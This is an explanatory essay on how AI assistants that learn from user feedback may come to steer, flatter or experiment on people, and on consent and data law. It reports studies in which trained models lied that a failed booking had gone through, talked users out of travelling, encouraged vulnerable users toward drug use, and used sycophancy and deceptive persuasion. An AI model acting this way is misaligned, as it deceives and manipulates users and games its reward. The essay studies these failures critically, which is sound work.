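An early test produced this kind of steering in language models. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one task, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. The model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. When the researchers used another model to filter bad conversations out of the training data, the trained model stopped lying.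 But because users who no longer want a ticket are much easier to satisfy, it learned to talk them out of travelling, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

In another task, users described temptations such as drug use. Only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, and the researchers had described these users as gullible or dependent on it. The model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the change, and it hardly lessened even when ordinary safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. The researchers had picked situations where they expected trouble, so the results show that such training can cause this behavior but give little indication of how often it does.

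A milder case reached the public in April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, after adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people in a small trial had liked it, and that the company launched it even though some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It thinks the ratings probably contributed to the behaviour, but it had made several changes at once.

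People sometimes reward influence that they might later regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases of the most common type. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Users gave well below average ratings when there were signs that they had acted on Claude's words against their own values, and many of them had expressed regret. A learner that relies on immediate ratings therefore misses much of the harm. But when Sharma and colleagues used a standard model of human preferences to pick the best of up to 32 responses, disempowering responses were about as common as before.

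Competition for an audience can create similar pressure. In simulations in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), training models to win over audiences raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In simulated elections, the same kind of training raised vote share by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. This happened even when the researchers told the models to stay truthful.

Flattery alone doesn't prove that a model has learned to steer people for reward. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured flattery at each stage of training in three small open models. Once the models had learned to copy example answers, their flattery scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But these models learned from fixed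 sets of human judgments, so they couldn't influence the people who made those judgments. The study is better evidence about where flattery comes from than about what happens when a system learns from users while serving them.

Developers can also tilt the result by choosing whom to ask. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human judgements about AI responses. In all three, people preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But for moral claims that the researchers' grader judged invalid, people voting on a public website still favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while annotators whom another project had recruited in five countries favoured the less agreeable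 one by 2.3. The researchers attribute such differences to who gives the judgements, which examples they see and what instructions they get.

The same study tested 14 models with and without a user profile placed just before the user's message. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. An assistant that remembers Nadia's views may therefore be more likely to tell her what she wants to hear.

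### Which preferences count?

Suppose the assistant's suggestions change what Nadia wants, and she becomes content with cheap late flights. Her answer is now true, so it is unclear whether the assistant has served her badly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for cases where a system gradually turns its own objectives into the user's wishes and then appears to serve them.

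Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the question with a man named Bob. If an AI system shows him conspiracy theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first showing at −100, but once it has changed him, he rates each later one at +100. After three showings the total is +100, and it keeps growing. His original self would want the system never to show him such things, and his altered self would want it always to. The result depends on which of his preferences the system has to satisfy:

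| Preferences that count | What the system does to Bob | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | It gains by changing him if the benefits last long enough |
| Those he has at the end | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those he has at the start | Leaves him alone | It would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one |
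| All those he could come to have | Leaves him alone | It can act only if none of his possible selves would be worse off, which often rules out everything |

A person can also start out wanting something he would dislike once he had it. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules and found that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They add that the same numbers can also describe a case where the influence looks good, such as one where Bob hates exercise until he gets fit. The system can't distinguish these cases from the numbers alone, so people have to decide what kind of influence is acceptable.

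This is also a problem for uninfluenceable learning, which assumes that some fact about the world determines what Nadia wants. If she forms a preference only while answering, there may be no such fact until the assistant asks. Developers then have to choose a baseline for her, as they do when they choose a default policy.

### What the remedies cost

Developers could write the questions in advance and forbid the assistant to change them. In the flight example, this removes the 2.4 that it gains from the leading question. But they also have to fix the options, the timing and the person it asks. If 70% of people say "price" while filing their expenses and 40% say it after a late flight, the assistant still gains 1.8 by choosing when to ask. Developers must also stop it from skipping questions whose answers would make its job harder, as the agent on the grid did.

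If the wording is fixed, the assistant can't follow up. Suppose one user in five cares most about avoiding a change of planes. If the question offers only price and evenings, the assistant will misread all of those users. A fixed question can also be slanted, so developers would need to compare different wordings on randomly chosen people before settling on one.

A more flexible arrangement would have one system write the questions and another act on the answers, with each scored separately. The first system would then gain nothing from an answer that made the second's job easier. But it is hard to decide how to score the first system. If developers reward it for reducing uncertainty, it will waste questions on things that don't affect any decision, as other systems do when they choose questions by information gain. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* warns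 that even an uninfluenceable learner may have a strong enough incentive to gather information that it would interrogate the user by force.

If developers instead reward the writer for answers that predict Nadia's later choices, the writer gains by making her more predictable. They could test its questions against choices she made before it asked, but those choices can't show whether she would like something she has never tried. An AI judge could rate the questions for fairness, but judges can be biased too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. Its rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than when the judges' instructions played those values down.

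The third remedy is to penalise a system for changing people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this with simulated users of a content recommender. They trained a model to predict how users' preferences would develop, then penalised the recommender when those preferences departed from a "safe" course, such as the one they would follow if it picked content at random. By their measure, a recommender trained for long-term engagement did 35% worse than one that considered only the next choice, and that one did 40% worse than the penalised one. The penalised system had an advantage because it was optimised for that measure. The method also needs a good model of how people change, and the researchers acknowledge that it will penalise some harmless changes.

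The flight example shows how this can limit learning. Each person whose answer moves from "evenings" to "price" raises the assistant's score by 6, so a penalty below 6 per person doesn't stop the steering. Suppose developers set the penalty at 7, and telling people about a night train would change what 40% of them want and make each of those people better off by 5. The average benefit is 2, but the average penalty is 2.8, so the assistant never mentions the train, and neither the assistant nor those people find out that they would like it.

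Developers could also train a model to resist pressure from users, but *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that this can make the model less reliable if it also stops responding to good reasons. Such an assistant might dismiss Nadia when she says it has misunderstood her.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits based on people's "meta-preferences", which include how far they are willing to let a system shift their preferences or beliefs. Nadia might welcome new travel ideas but not want the assistant to influence how much she values her evenings. Such a limit could permit the night train and still rule out the leading question. But someone has to ask her where the limit lies, and it shouldn't be the assistant, because the assistant gains if she sets a loose one.

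## When may a system experiment on people to learn what they value?

If Nadia has never taken a night train, she can't tell her assistant whether she would like one, and her records won't show whether she would either. The assistant can find out by booking her on one. If she hates it, she will have lost a night's sleep so that the assistant could learn her preference.

### Exploration and who pays for it

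Suppose the assistant books Nadia's train to a monthly meeting. Her usual train is worth 6 to her. A slower train has a quiet carriage, and the assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that this train is worth 8 to her and a 70% chance that it is worth 3, which averages 4.5. If the assistant always takes the action it thinks best, it will book the usual train every time and never learn whether she would prefer the slower one. Computer scientists call trying an option that looks worse in order to learn about it "exploration".

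One trip on the slower train leaves Nadia 1.5 worse off on average. There is a 30% chance that the train suits her, in which case she gains 2 on every later trip, so each later trip adds 0.6 on average. If one journey is enough to tell whether it suits her, the trial is worthwhile when she will make at least three more trips. A cruder method picks a train at random on a fixed share of trips, so it still sometimes puts her on the worse train long after the assistant knows which one that is.

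Nadia bears any loss from this trial and also gets the benefit. When a developer tests a feature on some users before offering it to others, one group bears the risk and another can get most of the benefit. Suppose a test on 1,000 people has a 50% chance of making each of them lose 1 unit, for an expected total loss of 500. If it goes well instead, each of a million later users gains 0.05, for an expected total gain of 25,000. The expected gain is far larger than the expected loss, but the 1,000 bear all the risk. Even if they also gain 0.05 when the test goes well, each can expect to lose 0.475, while each later user can expect to gain 0.025.

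The expected gain is also much larger than the losses from asking people first. If each person loses 0.05 by reading an invitation and one in ten accepts, the developer has to invite 10,000 people to get 1,000 volunteers, for a total loss of 500. Paying each volunteer the equivalent of 0.5 adds another 500, which brings the total to 4% of the expected gain. The developer could also start with ten people, since a loss of 1 each would often show up before the other 990 were exposed to it. But volunteers may differ from everyone else, and people who know about a test may behave differently, which is the usual reason researchers give for not asking.

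### What research ethics requires

The rules for research on people grew out of abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, starts from two American documents that followed, the Belmont Report and a set of federal regulations known as the Common Rule. Applied to a system that experiments on its users, the main requirements are:

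- Consent. People choose whether to take part, and they know the risks when they choose.
- Low risk. Researchers keep possible harm as small as they can, and the benefits must outweigh it.
- Fair sharing. The same groups shouldn't always bear the burden while others get the benefit.
- Independent review. A committee with no stake in the result examines the plan first.
- Real uncertainty. Researchers don't give anyone a treatment they already know to be worse than one she could get elsewhere.

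Exploration is hard to reconcile with the last requirement. The assistant doesn't know which train is better for Nadia, but it estimates that the trial will make her next journey worse. She can make up the loss on later trips, but the 1,000 testers can't make up theirs, so their agreement matters much more.

Experiments on people don't always require their consent. In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, sets conditions for going without it. The risks must be no greater than those of daily life, there must be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be worth it. Researchers must then tell people about the experiment as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. If the study takes place in a community, such as a school, researchers also need permission from whoever is responsible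 for it.

AI researchers who collect data from people often don't report an independent ethical review or consent. McKee used a language model to check papers from two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. Of those that had collected new data from people, about 26% reported a review and 18% reported consent. Some of the others may have had a review or obtained consent without mentioning it.

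### Facebook's experiment on emotions

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports an experiment on whether emotions spread online. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts by friends from the news feeds of 689,003 people. For one group, each post containing a positive word had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden whenever a person loaded their feed. For another group, the same odds applied to posts containing a negative word. For control groups, Facebook hid posts at random.

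People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and 0.4 more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts used 0.7 fewer negative words per thousand and 0.6 more positive ones. No effect was larger than 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers concluded that friends' emotions affect our moods, but they counted words and didn't ask anyone how they felt. Some people may also have been affected much more than the average. Facebook picked people by their user ID, so the sample presumably included some who were already depressed.

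The researchers argued that everyone had consented by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy. Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014) notes some doubt about whether the research clauses were in effect at the time. Even if they were, Singh points out that people accept such terms because they are complex and not open to negotiation. Someone who clicked "agree" years earlier did not know this experiment would take place, so she made no decision about it.

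The journal later published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which Verma wrote that Facebook's practices may not have been "fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent". But in comments published by Carnegie Mellon University, the ethicist Alex London said that explicit consent would have been better, though not necessary, and that comparing the study to truly egregious abuses encourages people to see all research as suspect. London also co-wrote an article in *Nature*, on behalf of 27 other ethicists, warning that misjudging such studies would drive them underground. Facebook already filtered everyone's feed and tested changes to the filter, and it could have kept this test to itself.

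Facebook apologised and, according to *Companies Are Running Experiments on Millions of Users Every Year*, set up a panel of privacy and security experts to review research that goes beyond routine product testing.

Schechter and Bravo-Lillo (2014), in *Using Ethical-Response Surveys to Identify Sources of Disapproval and Concern*, described the experiment to 3,539 people and found that those who had already heard of it responded very differently from those who hadn't. A developer therefore can't learn from public anger alone what people would have said if asked beforehand.

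### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team used AI accounts to argue with people on Change My View, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there for others to challenge, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's anonymous summary, the researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. They excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of the original 1,061.

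| Kind of comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, given only the post | 17% |
| AI, also given a profile of the person | 18% |
| AI, trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Ordinary comments by people | 3% |

To build the profiles, another AI model read up to 100 of a person's earlier posts and comments and guessed her age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. This intrusion gained the researchers almost nothing, since the difference between 17% and 18% could easily be due to chance. The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because the team didn't randomly choose which posts would get no AI reply. It also dropped more than half of the posts, which would distort the result if the AI comments affected who deleted their posts.

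The forum banned AI comments, and neither its members nor its volunteer moderators knew about the study until the team told the moderators afterwards. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that some of the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the instructions for the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

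The researchers replied that people come to the forum to hear opposing arguments, that telling them about the AI would have made the study impossible, and that a researcher had checked every comment for harm. They thought the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, said the forum may no longer work if members can't trust that they are talking to people, a harm that checking individual comments could not catch.

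The team wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The university later said that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The university said this advice wasn't binding. At first it gave the lead researcher a formal warning and defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit then banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data. The university promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

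The study fails Hurst's condition of community permission. She thought the trauma therapist account probably made it more than low-risk, though she added that a committee might not have foreseen that account. The researchers' best argument is that no other method would have worked, because people who know they are in a study behave differently. Later work weakens this argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The gap supports the Zurich team's belief that people respond differently in natural settings, but Kalla measured it without using a forum that forbids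 AI.

### Why product tests escape review

The Common Rule defines research as systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A company that compares two versions of a page can argue that this isn't research because it only wants a better page. Even if it does want general knowledge, it may not have to comply. Verma noted that the Common Rule didn't bind Facebook as a private company. Other legal limits may still apply.

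A university can also stay outside the rules by leaving the experiment to a company. Cornell's review board decided that the Facebook study didn't fall under its programme because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* describes a test of vaccination adverts in six countries. The researchers didn't seek consent, and their review board accepted this because Meta, Facebook's owner, ran the test and gave them only totals.

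Most of these tests are harmless. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that they usually compare wordings or layouts. For sensitive subjects, it recommends that researchers use their own website, where they can ask for consent or explain the test afterwards.

A value learner easily falls into this gap. When Nadia's assistant puts her on the slower train, it does so to learn about Nadia, not to contribute to science. But the journey is just as unpleasant whether or not anyone publishes the result, so the purpose of a trial is a poor guide to how much protection she needs.

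### Do people object to experiments, or to what is in them?

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) argues that people are too suspicious of experiments. In the first study, people rated ways a hospital director could get doctors to follow a safety checklist. Printing it on doctors' badges scored 3.93 out of 5 for appropriateness, and putting it on posters scored 4.35. Randomly assigning patients to one or the other scored only 2.74, although people found each acceptable on its own.

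Researchers ran 16 studies with 5,873 people and analysed comments from some of them. When these people read about an experiment, 18% complained about missing consent or notice. Fewer than 1% did so when they read that someone had imposed a policy without an experiment, even though nobody had asked for consent there either.

This reaction can leave people worse off. The education company Pearson faced criticism for showing some students encouraging messages in its software and others none. Students without the messages attempted more problems. A company that feared such criticism might have given everyone the messages without learning of this effect.

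Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert is a problem for 30%, and so is a peanut one, but an experiment that hands out both at random is a problem for 60%. Nobody has to dislike experiments for this to happen. The figures that Meyer and colleagues published for seven other settings fit this account fairly well:

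| Setting | Object to A | Object to B | A and B added | Object to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 24.3% | 21.2% |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Reducing poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 39.9% | 31.7% |
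| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 39.5% | 21.9% |

The fourth column is an upper limit, because it assumes that nobody objects to both policies. To account for people who do, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 99 new people to rate both. They estimated that each person's less-liked policy would score 3.44 on average in these settings, compared with 3.48 for the experiments. They left out two other scenarios, including the hospital, because they thought the descriptions of the experiments added new reasons to object. For example, the hospital director withholds a safety measure that is known to be available only in the experiment's description.

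Heck, Chabris and colleagues replied with five studies in which the same people judged both the policies and the experiment (*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, 2020). They maintained that some people accept both policies and still reject the test. Mazar and colleagues repeated the original study and ran six variations, then concluded that this aversion to experiments was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli answered in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (2023) that the exact repeat had reproduced the effect and that the variations had changed too much. It seems safest to say that the effect is real for some descriptions and that nobody can yet predict which.

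The argument of Meyer and colleagues works best when an organisation would otherwise impose one of the options untested. Facebook was going to filter people's feeds anyway, but it had no plan to hide happy posts from everyone. If the Zurich team hadn't run its study, those members would not have encountered the trauma victims it invented. The argument is also harder to apply to exploration, because exploration tries options that look worse, and people are likely to object to those options even outside an experiment.

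### Experiments that nobody chose

In all of these cases, a person decided what to test, but some systems experiment on people autonomously. Bird, Barocas and colleagues drew attention to these systems in *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016). They considered the ethical questions urgent because such systems affect services that many people depend on, including transport and healthcare.

Facebook's researchers could have shown a committee in advance which posts they meant to hide. A system that explores chooses each trial based on the last result, so nobody can give Nadia or a committee a complete list in advance. Asking her before each trial makes sense for the slower train, because with ten later trips the trial is worth 4.5, far more than the query cost of 0.05. But an assistant might also vary the order of her notifications and when it sends reminders, perhaps 300 times a month. If it asked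 about each change, the query costs would total 15, probably more than she could gain, and she would soon approve every request without reading it.

She could instead consent to a range of experiments, which a committee could also review. She might allow trials with trains and reminders but none with medical appointments, and limit how bad a single trial may be and how much harm all of them together may do her in a month. The limits on harm depend on the assistant's estimates of how bad a trial may be, but it experiments because it doesn't know that. A limit on the kind of trial is safer because she can check it without relying on those estimates.

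Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking if they would help find out. Nadia's assistant could do the same when she sets the range, and show her afterwards what it tried. She could then withdraw her permission, or point out that she disliked the slower train only because she had a cold.

Nadia's consent doesn't cover other people. If the assistant moves her meetings to eight o'clock to see how she copes, her colleagues have to get up early too. Singh says everyone an agent's action may harm should ideally consent to it. In an office, that probably means limiting such trials to things that affect only Nadia, or getting the team to agree first.

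How a system chooses its trials can also spread the burden unfairly. If it explores where it has most to learn, it will experiment most on the people it knows least about, such as new users and those unlike the majority. These people may benefit most from being understood, but only if the system uses the results to help them. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* gives the example of companies and agencies testing biometric and payment systems in refugee camps. Refugees who need the food that such a system controls can hardly refuse to take part.

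## Who should set the limit, and by what rule?

An assistant has to stop asking, watching and testing at some point. In most of the examples so far, its developers set that point by choosing a query cost. They could use a different kind of rule, and someone else could choose it.

### Four rules and one sensitive question

Suppose Nadia asks a health assistant to order something for back pain. It can choose between two medicines, and the stronger one isn't safe in pregnancy. The assistant puts the chance that she is pregnant at 2%. Most people wouldn't mind if it asked, but she may have had a miscarriage last month, or she may not want a company to hold the answer. The assistant could follow any of four rules:

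- A price: it asks if the answer is worth more than the query cost.
- A fixed budget: it may ask a set number of questions per task, on any subject.
- Consent: it raises a sensitive subject only with people who have agreed to that, however useful the answer would be.
- Caution: it doesn't ask, and avoids any action that might be seriously wrong. Here it orders the weaker medicine.

To compare them, suppose the stronger medicine is worth 1 to someone who isn't pregnant and −500 to someone who is, and the weaker one is worth 0.4 to anyone. Without asking, the assistant should order the weaker one. With a truthful answer, the expected value is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.988, so the answer adds 0.588. Suppose also that being asked is worth −0.1 to nine people in ten and −2 to the tenth, an average of −0.29.

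| Rule | What the assistant does | Result for someone who hardly minds | Result for someone who minds a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, at the average cost | Asks | 0.89 | −1.01 |
| Budget, with a question left | Asks | 0.89 | −1.01 |
| Budget, used up | Orders the weaker medicine | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Consent, with accurate settings | Asks only those who allow it | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Caution | Orders the weaker medicine | 0.40 | 0.40 |

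A price works best when the stakes vary a lot between decisions, because it is the only one of these rules that depends on the size of the benefit. For the same reason, it allows any intrusion if the benefit is large enough. If the stronger medicine were worth 5, the answer would be worth about 4.5, and the assistant would ask even someone who loses 2 by being asked. She might accept that, since she gets the medicine. But suppose her answer would also improve the advice to a million other users by 0.00001 each. That adds 10 to the benefit, so the assistant would ask her even if she would lose 9.

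A budget doesn't require an estimate of how much a question burdens the user or what its answer is worth, and Nadia can easily check that the assistant keeps to it. This makes it useful when developers don't trust the assistant's estimates. But a budget ignores the stakes, so an assistant that has used its only question on the delivery time can't ask about pregnancy. Even in ordinary customer service tasks, a cap of one question kept only about half of the gain from asking. Developers could exempt urgent questions from the cap, but the assistant would then have to judge what is urgent.

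Consent protects Nadia when other people would gain from her answer, and she doesn't have to explain why she minds. *Proactive Service Agents* describes how a system could apply such a rule. The system keeps a record of what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when, and changes it only after verifying that she has given, changed or withdrawn permission. Even if the assistant estimates that she would be willing to talk about pregnancy, it still needs her permission. It looks for the best action among those the record allows, so developers can still apply a penalty to anything within her limits.

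A consent rule also blocks questions that people would have welcomed. Nadia may have ruled out questions about pregnancy two years ago, without imagining that the answer might decide which painkiller she got. The assistant could instead tell her that the stronger medicine isn't safe in pregnancy and let her choose. This spares her the question, but her choice is still evidence of whether she is pregnant. If everyone who is pregnant picks the weaker medicine, and one in ten of the others do too, then her picking it raises the chance that she is pregnant from 2% to about 17%. Her consent therefore has to cover what the assistant infers and stores, as well as what it asks.

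Many systems already ask for consent in a way that protects people poorly. In the usual method, "notice and choice", a company tells people what information it will collect and use, then asks them to agree. Singh traces this method to work by Alan Westin in 1967, and objects that people can't work out how a company might combine that information with other data. Valid consent also requires that people pay attention and that whoever asks doesn't mislead them, so someone who taps "allow all" at the end of a long setup hasn't really consented. Singh wants a method that is explicit without being tedious, which is difficult because each distinction that makes a permission more precise also gives Nadia more to read.

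Caution is the best rule when the safe option is nearly as good as the alternative, or when people are likely to answer a sensitive question wrongly. If one pregnant user in twenty says she isn't pregnant, perhaps because she doesn't know yet, the average result of asking falls from 0.988 to about 0.49. Subtracting 0.1 for the burden of the question, which applies even to someone who hardly minds, leaves 0.39, slightly less than the 0.40 from ordering the weaker medicine. But if people answer reliably, caution gives 98% of them a worse medicine than they could have had. They may never find out, and the assistant learns nothing that would help it choose better next time. Caution also requires a safe option. If Nadia reports chest pain, waiting because it is unsure may be the riskiest thing the assistant can do.

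### Learning how much someone minds

Consent does best in the table because the table assumes that the assistant already knows who minds the question. The assistant could ask, "Do you mind questions about pregnancy?", but someone who has just had a miscarriage may find that almost as painful as the original question. To decide whether to ask it, the assistant would first need to know how much she would mind being asked, and the same problem repeats without end. If it searches her messages for signs of how she feels, it invades her privacy instead. If it asks about pregnancy and watches how she reacts, the question has already caused any distress the assistant was trying to measure.

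The regress matters less at each step because each further answer can improve the decision by less. In the example, the answer about pregnancy is worth 0.588. Asking everyone gives an average result of 0.70 after the query cost, and asking only those who don't mind gives 0.84, so knowing who minds is worth 0.14. Knowing who would mind being asked whether they mind is worth even less. An assistant can therefore stop after a step or two without losing much, as long as it has a reasonable starting assumption.

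Developers could start with a cautious default, where the assistant treats certain subjects as off limits until the user raises them. Nobody has to answer anything, but people who wouldn't have minded the questions lose the benefit of them. With these numbers, never asking gives a better average result than asking everyone only if more than about 26% of people mind a lot. Developers might still prefer never asking when only 10% mind a lot, to protect that minority from serious distress at a modest loss to everyone else.

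Another option is to show Nadia a list of subjects, including health, money and family, when she first uses the assistant, and let her rule any of them out. A general list is less painful than a question about pregnancy, and she has to fill it in only once. If filling it in makes her worse off by 0.2 and the list improves each later decision of this kind by 0.14, it is worthwhile after two decisions. But people often keep the default settings, so the developers' choice of default still decides what happens to many users. Nadia also needs to be able to change her choices easily, because a subject can suddenly become painful.

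The assistant could also learn from the questions Nadia ignores. Suppose that people who mind a question a lot ignore it 60% of the time, and others ignore it 20% of the time because they are busy. If Nadia ignores one question about pregnancy, the chance that she minds rises from 10% to 25%. If she ignores a second, it rises to 50%. An assistant that stops at 26% would therefore ask her twice before dropping the subject. *Proactive Service Agents* lets an ignored prompt change the system's beliefs about the user but not its permissions. This is sensible because the assistant can then ask less when a user is silent, without ever treating the silence as permission to ask more.

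### Who judges the cost?

Suppose being asked the question would make Nadia worse off by 2, but the assistant estimates 0.1. It asks, learns that she isn't pregnant and orders the right medicine. It calculates that asking improved the expected result by 0.49, but on average she is 1.41 worse off than if it had ordered the weaker medicine without asking. A developer who checks only whether the orders were right won't notice the mistake.

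Even an honest system can underestimate how much its questions burden a person, just as it can be too confident about what she wants. This gets worse if developers score the system on its task results minus its own estimate of the burden. It can then raise its score by estimating low, or by learning to ask in ways that discourage complaints. So it is reasonable to let the system estimate the burden, but someone else has to be able to overrule it.

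A developer that uses people's answers to improve its products has a reason to set the query cost low. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, forbids them to pursue revenue for the company. That rule does not apply to the staff who decide how much weight a user's privacy gets.

Nadia is the natural choice to set her own limits, and a separate program could enforce them so that the assistant can't reinterpret them. OpenAI recommends recording each agreement between a user and one of its agents about a task in a form that software can check, with fields for the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum spending. The same record could list subjects that the agent may not raise. But Nadia can't see everything the assistant infers about her, so independent auditors also need to compare its estimates of the burden with what users report.

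### Asking a sample instead of everyone

A developer that wants to know how many people mind a question doesn't have to ask them all. For a random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error on a share p is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 1,000 randomly chosen people split evenly on a question, the margin of error is about 3.1 percentage points at 95% confidence. The size of the population hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so 1,000 people tell a developer about as much about a country of 100 million as about a city of 100,000. If each answer costs a person 0.05 units, the survey costs 50 units in total, and asking a million users would cost 50,000.

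If 10% of the sample say they would mind the pregnancy question a lot, the margin of error is about 1.9 points. The true share is then almost certainly well below the 26% at which a cautious default would start to give a better average result. But the assistant can't tell from the survey whether Nadia is in the 10%, and a larger survey would only shrink the margin.

Sampling also spreads the burden less evenly than it seems to. A survey of 1,000 people will include about 50 members of a group that makes up 5% of the population, so the margin of error for that group is about 14 percentage points. If a developer surveys 1,000 of its million users, it has to survey 1,000 members of a group of 10,000 to get equally precise results for that group. Each member is then 100 times as likely to be surveyed, and researchers often ask small groups more than their share of questions already.

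Developers consult people about how their models should behave. In 2025 OpenAI reported pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and commented on proposed rules. The 3-point margin applies only if a developer picks people at random and most of them take part. When OpenAI published a new version of the *Model Spec* in October 2026, it also asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). An open invitation can bring in objections that the designers of a survey would not have anticipated. It is a poor way to measure how common those objections are, because people with strong views are the most likely to reply.

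Even a perfect sample wouldn't settle the moral question of whether the majority should set the limit. Ninety per cent of people might be happy for an assistant to ask everyone about pregnancy, but the people hurt by the question would be among the other ten per cent.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, includes a principle called data minimisation, which requires organisations to collect only personal data that are "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose. In Nadia's case, the assistant needs to know only whether the stronger medicine is safe for her, not her due date. The company can't keep the answer just in case it becomes useful. A separate principle restricts new uses of the data, such as advertising baby clothes to her.

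Health data get stronger protection. A company may process them only if it meets one of several listed conditions, such as having the person's explicit consent, which she can withdraw at any time. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy can count as health data even when the medicines need no prescription. Nadia's order for a painkiller may therefore get this protection before the assistant has asked her anything.

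Data minimisation allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose, so it limits an AI that learns people's values less than it limits most software. An online shop can't easily explain why it needs to know how Nadia gets on with her sister, but almost everything about her is relevant to a company whose purpose is to learn what she values. A narrower purpose, such as choosing a painkiller, would limit the assistant much more. The principle also doesn't protect her time, so an assistant could ask her forty harmless questions a day without breaching it.

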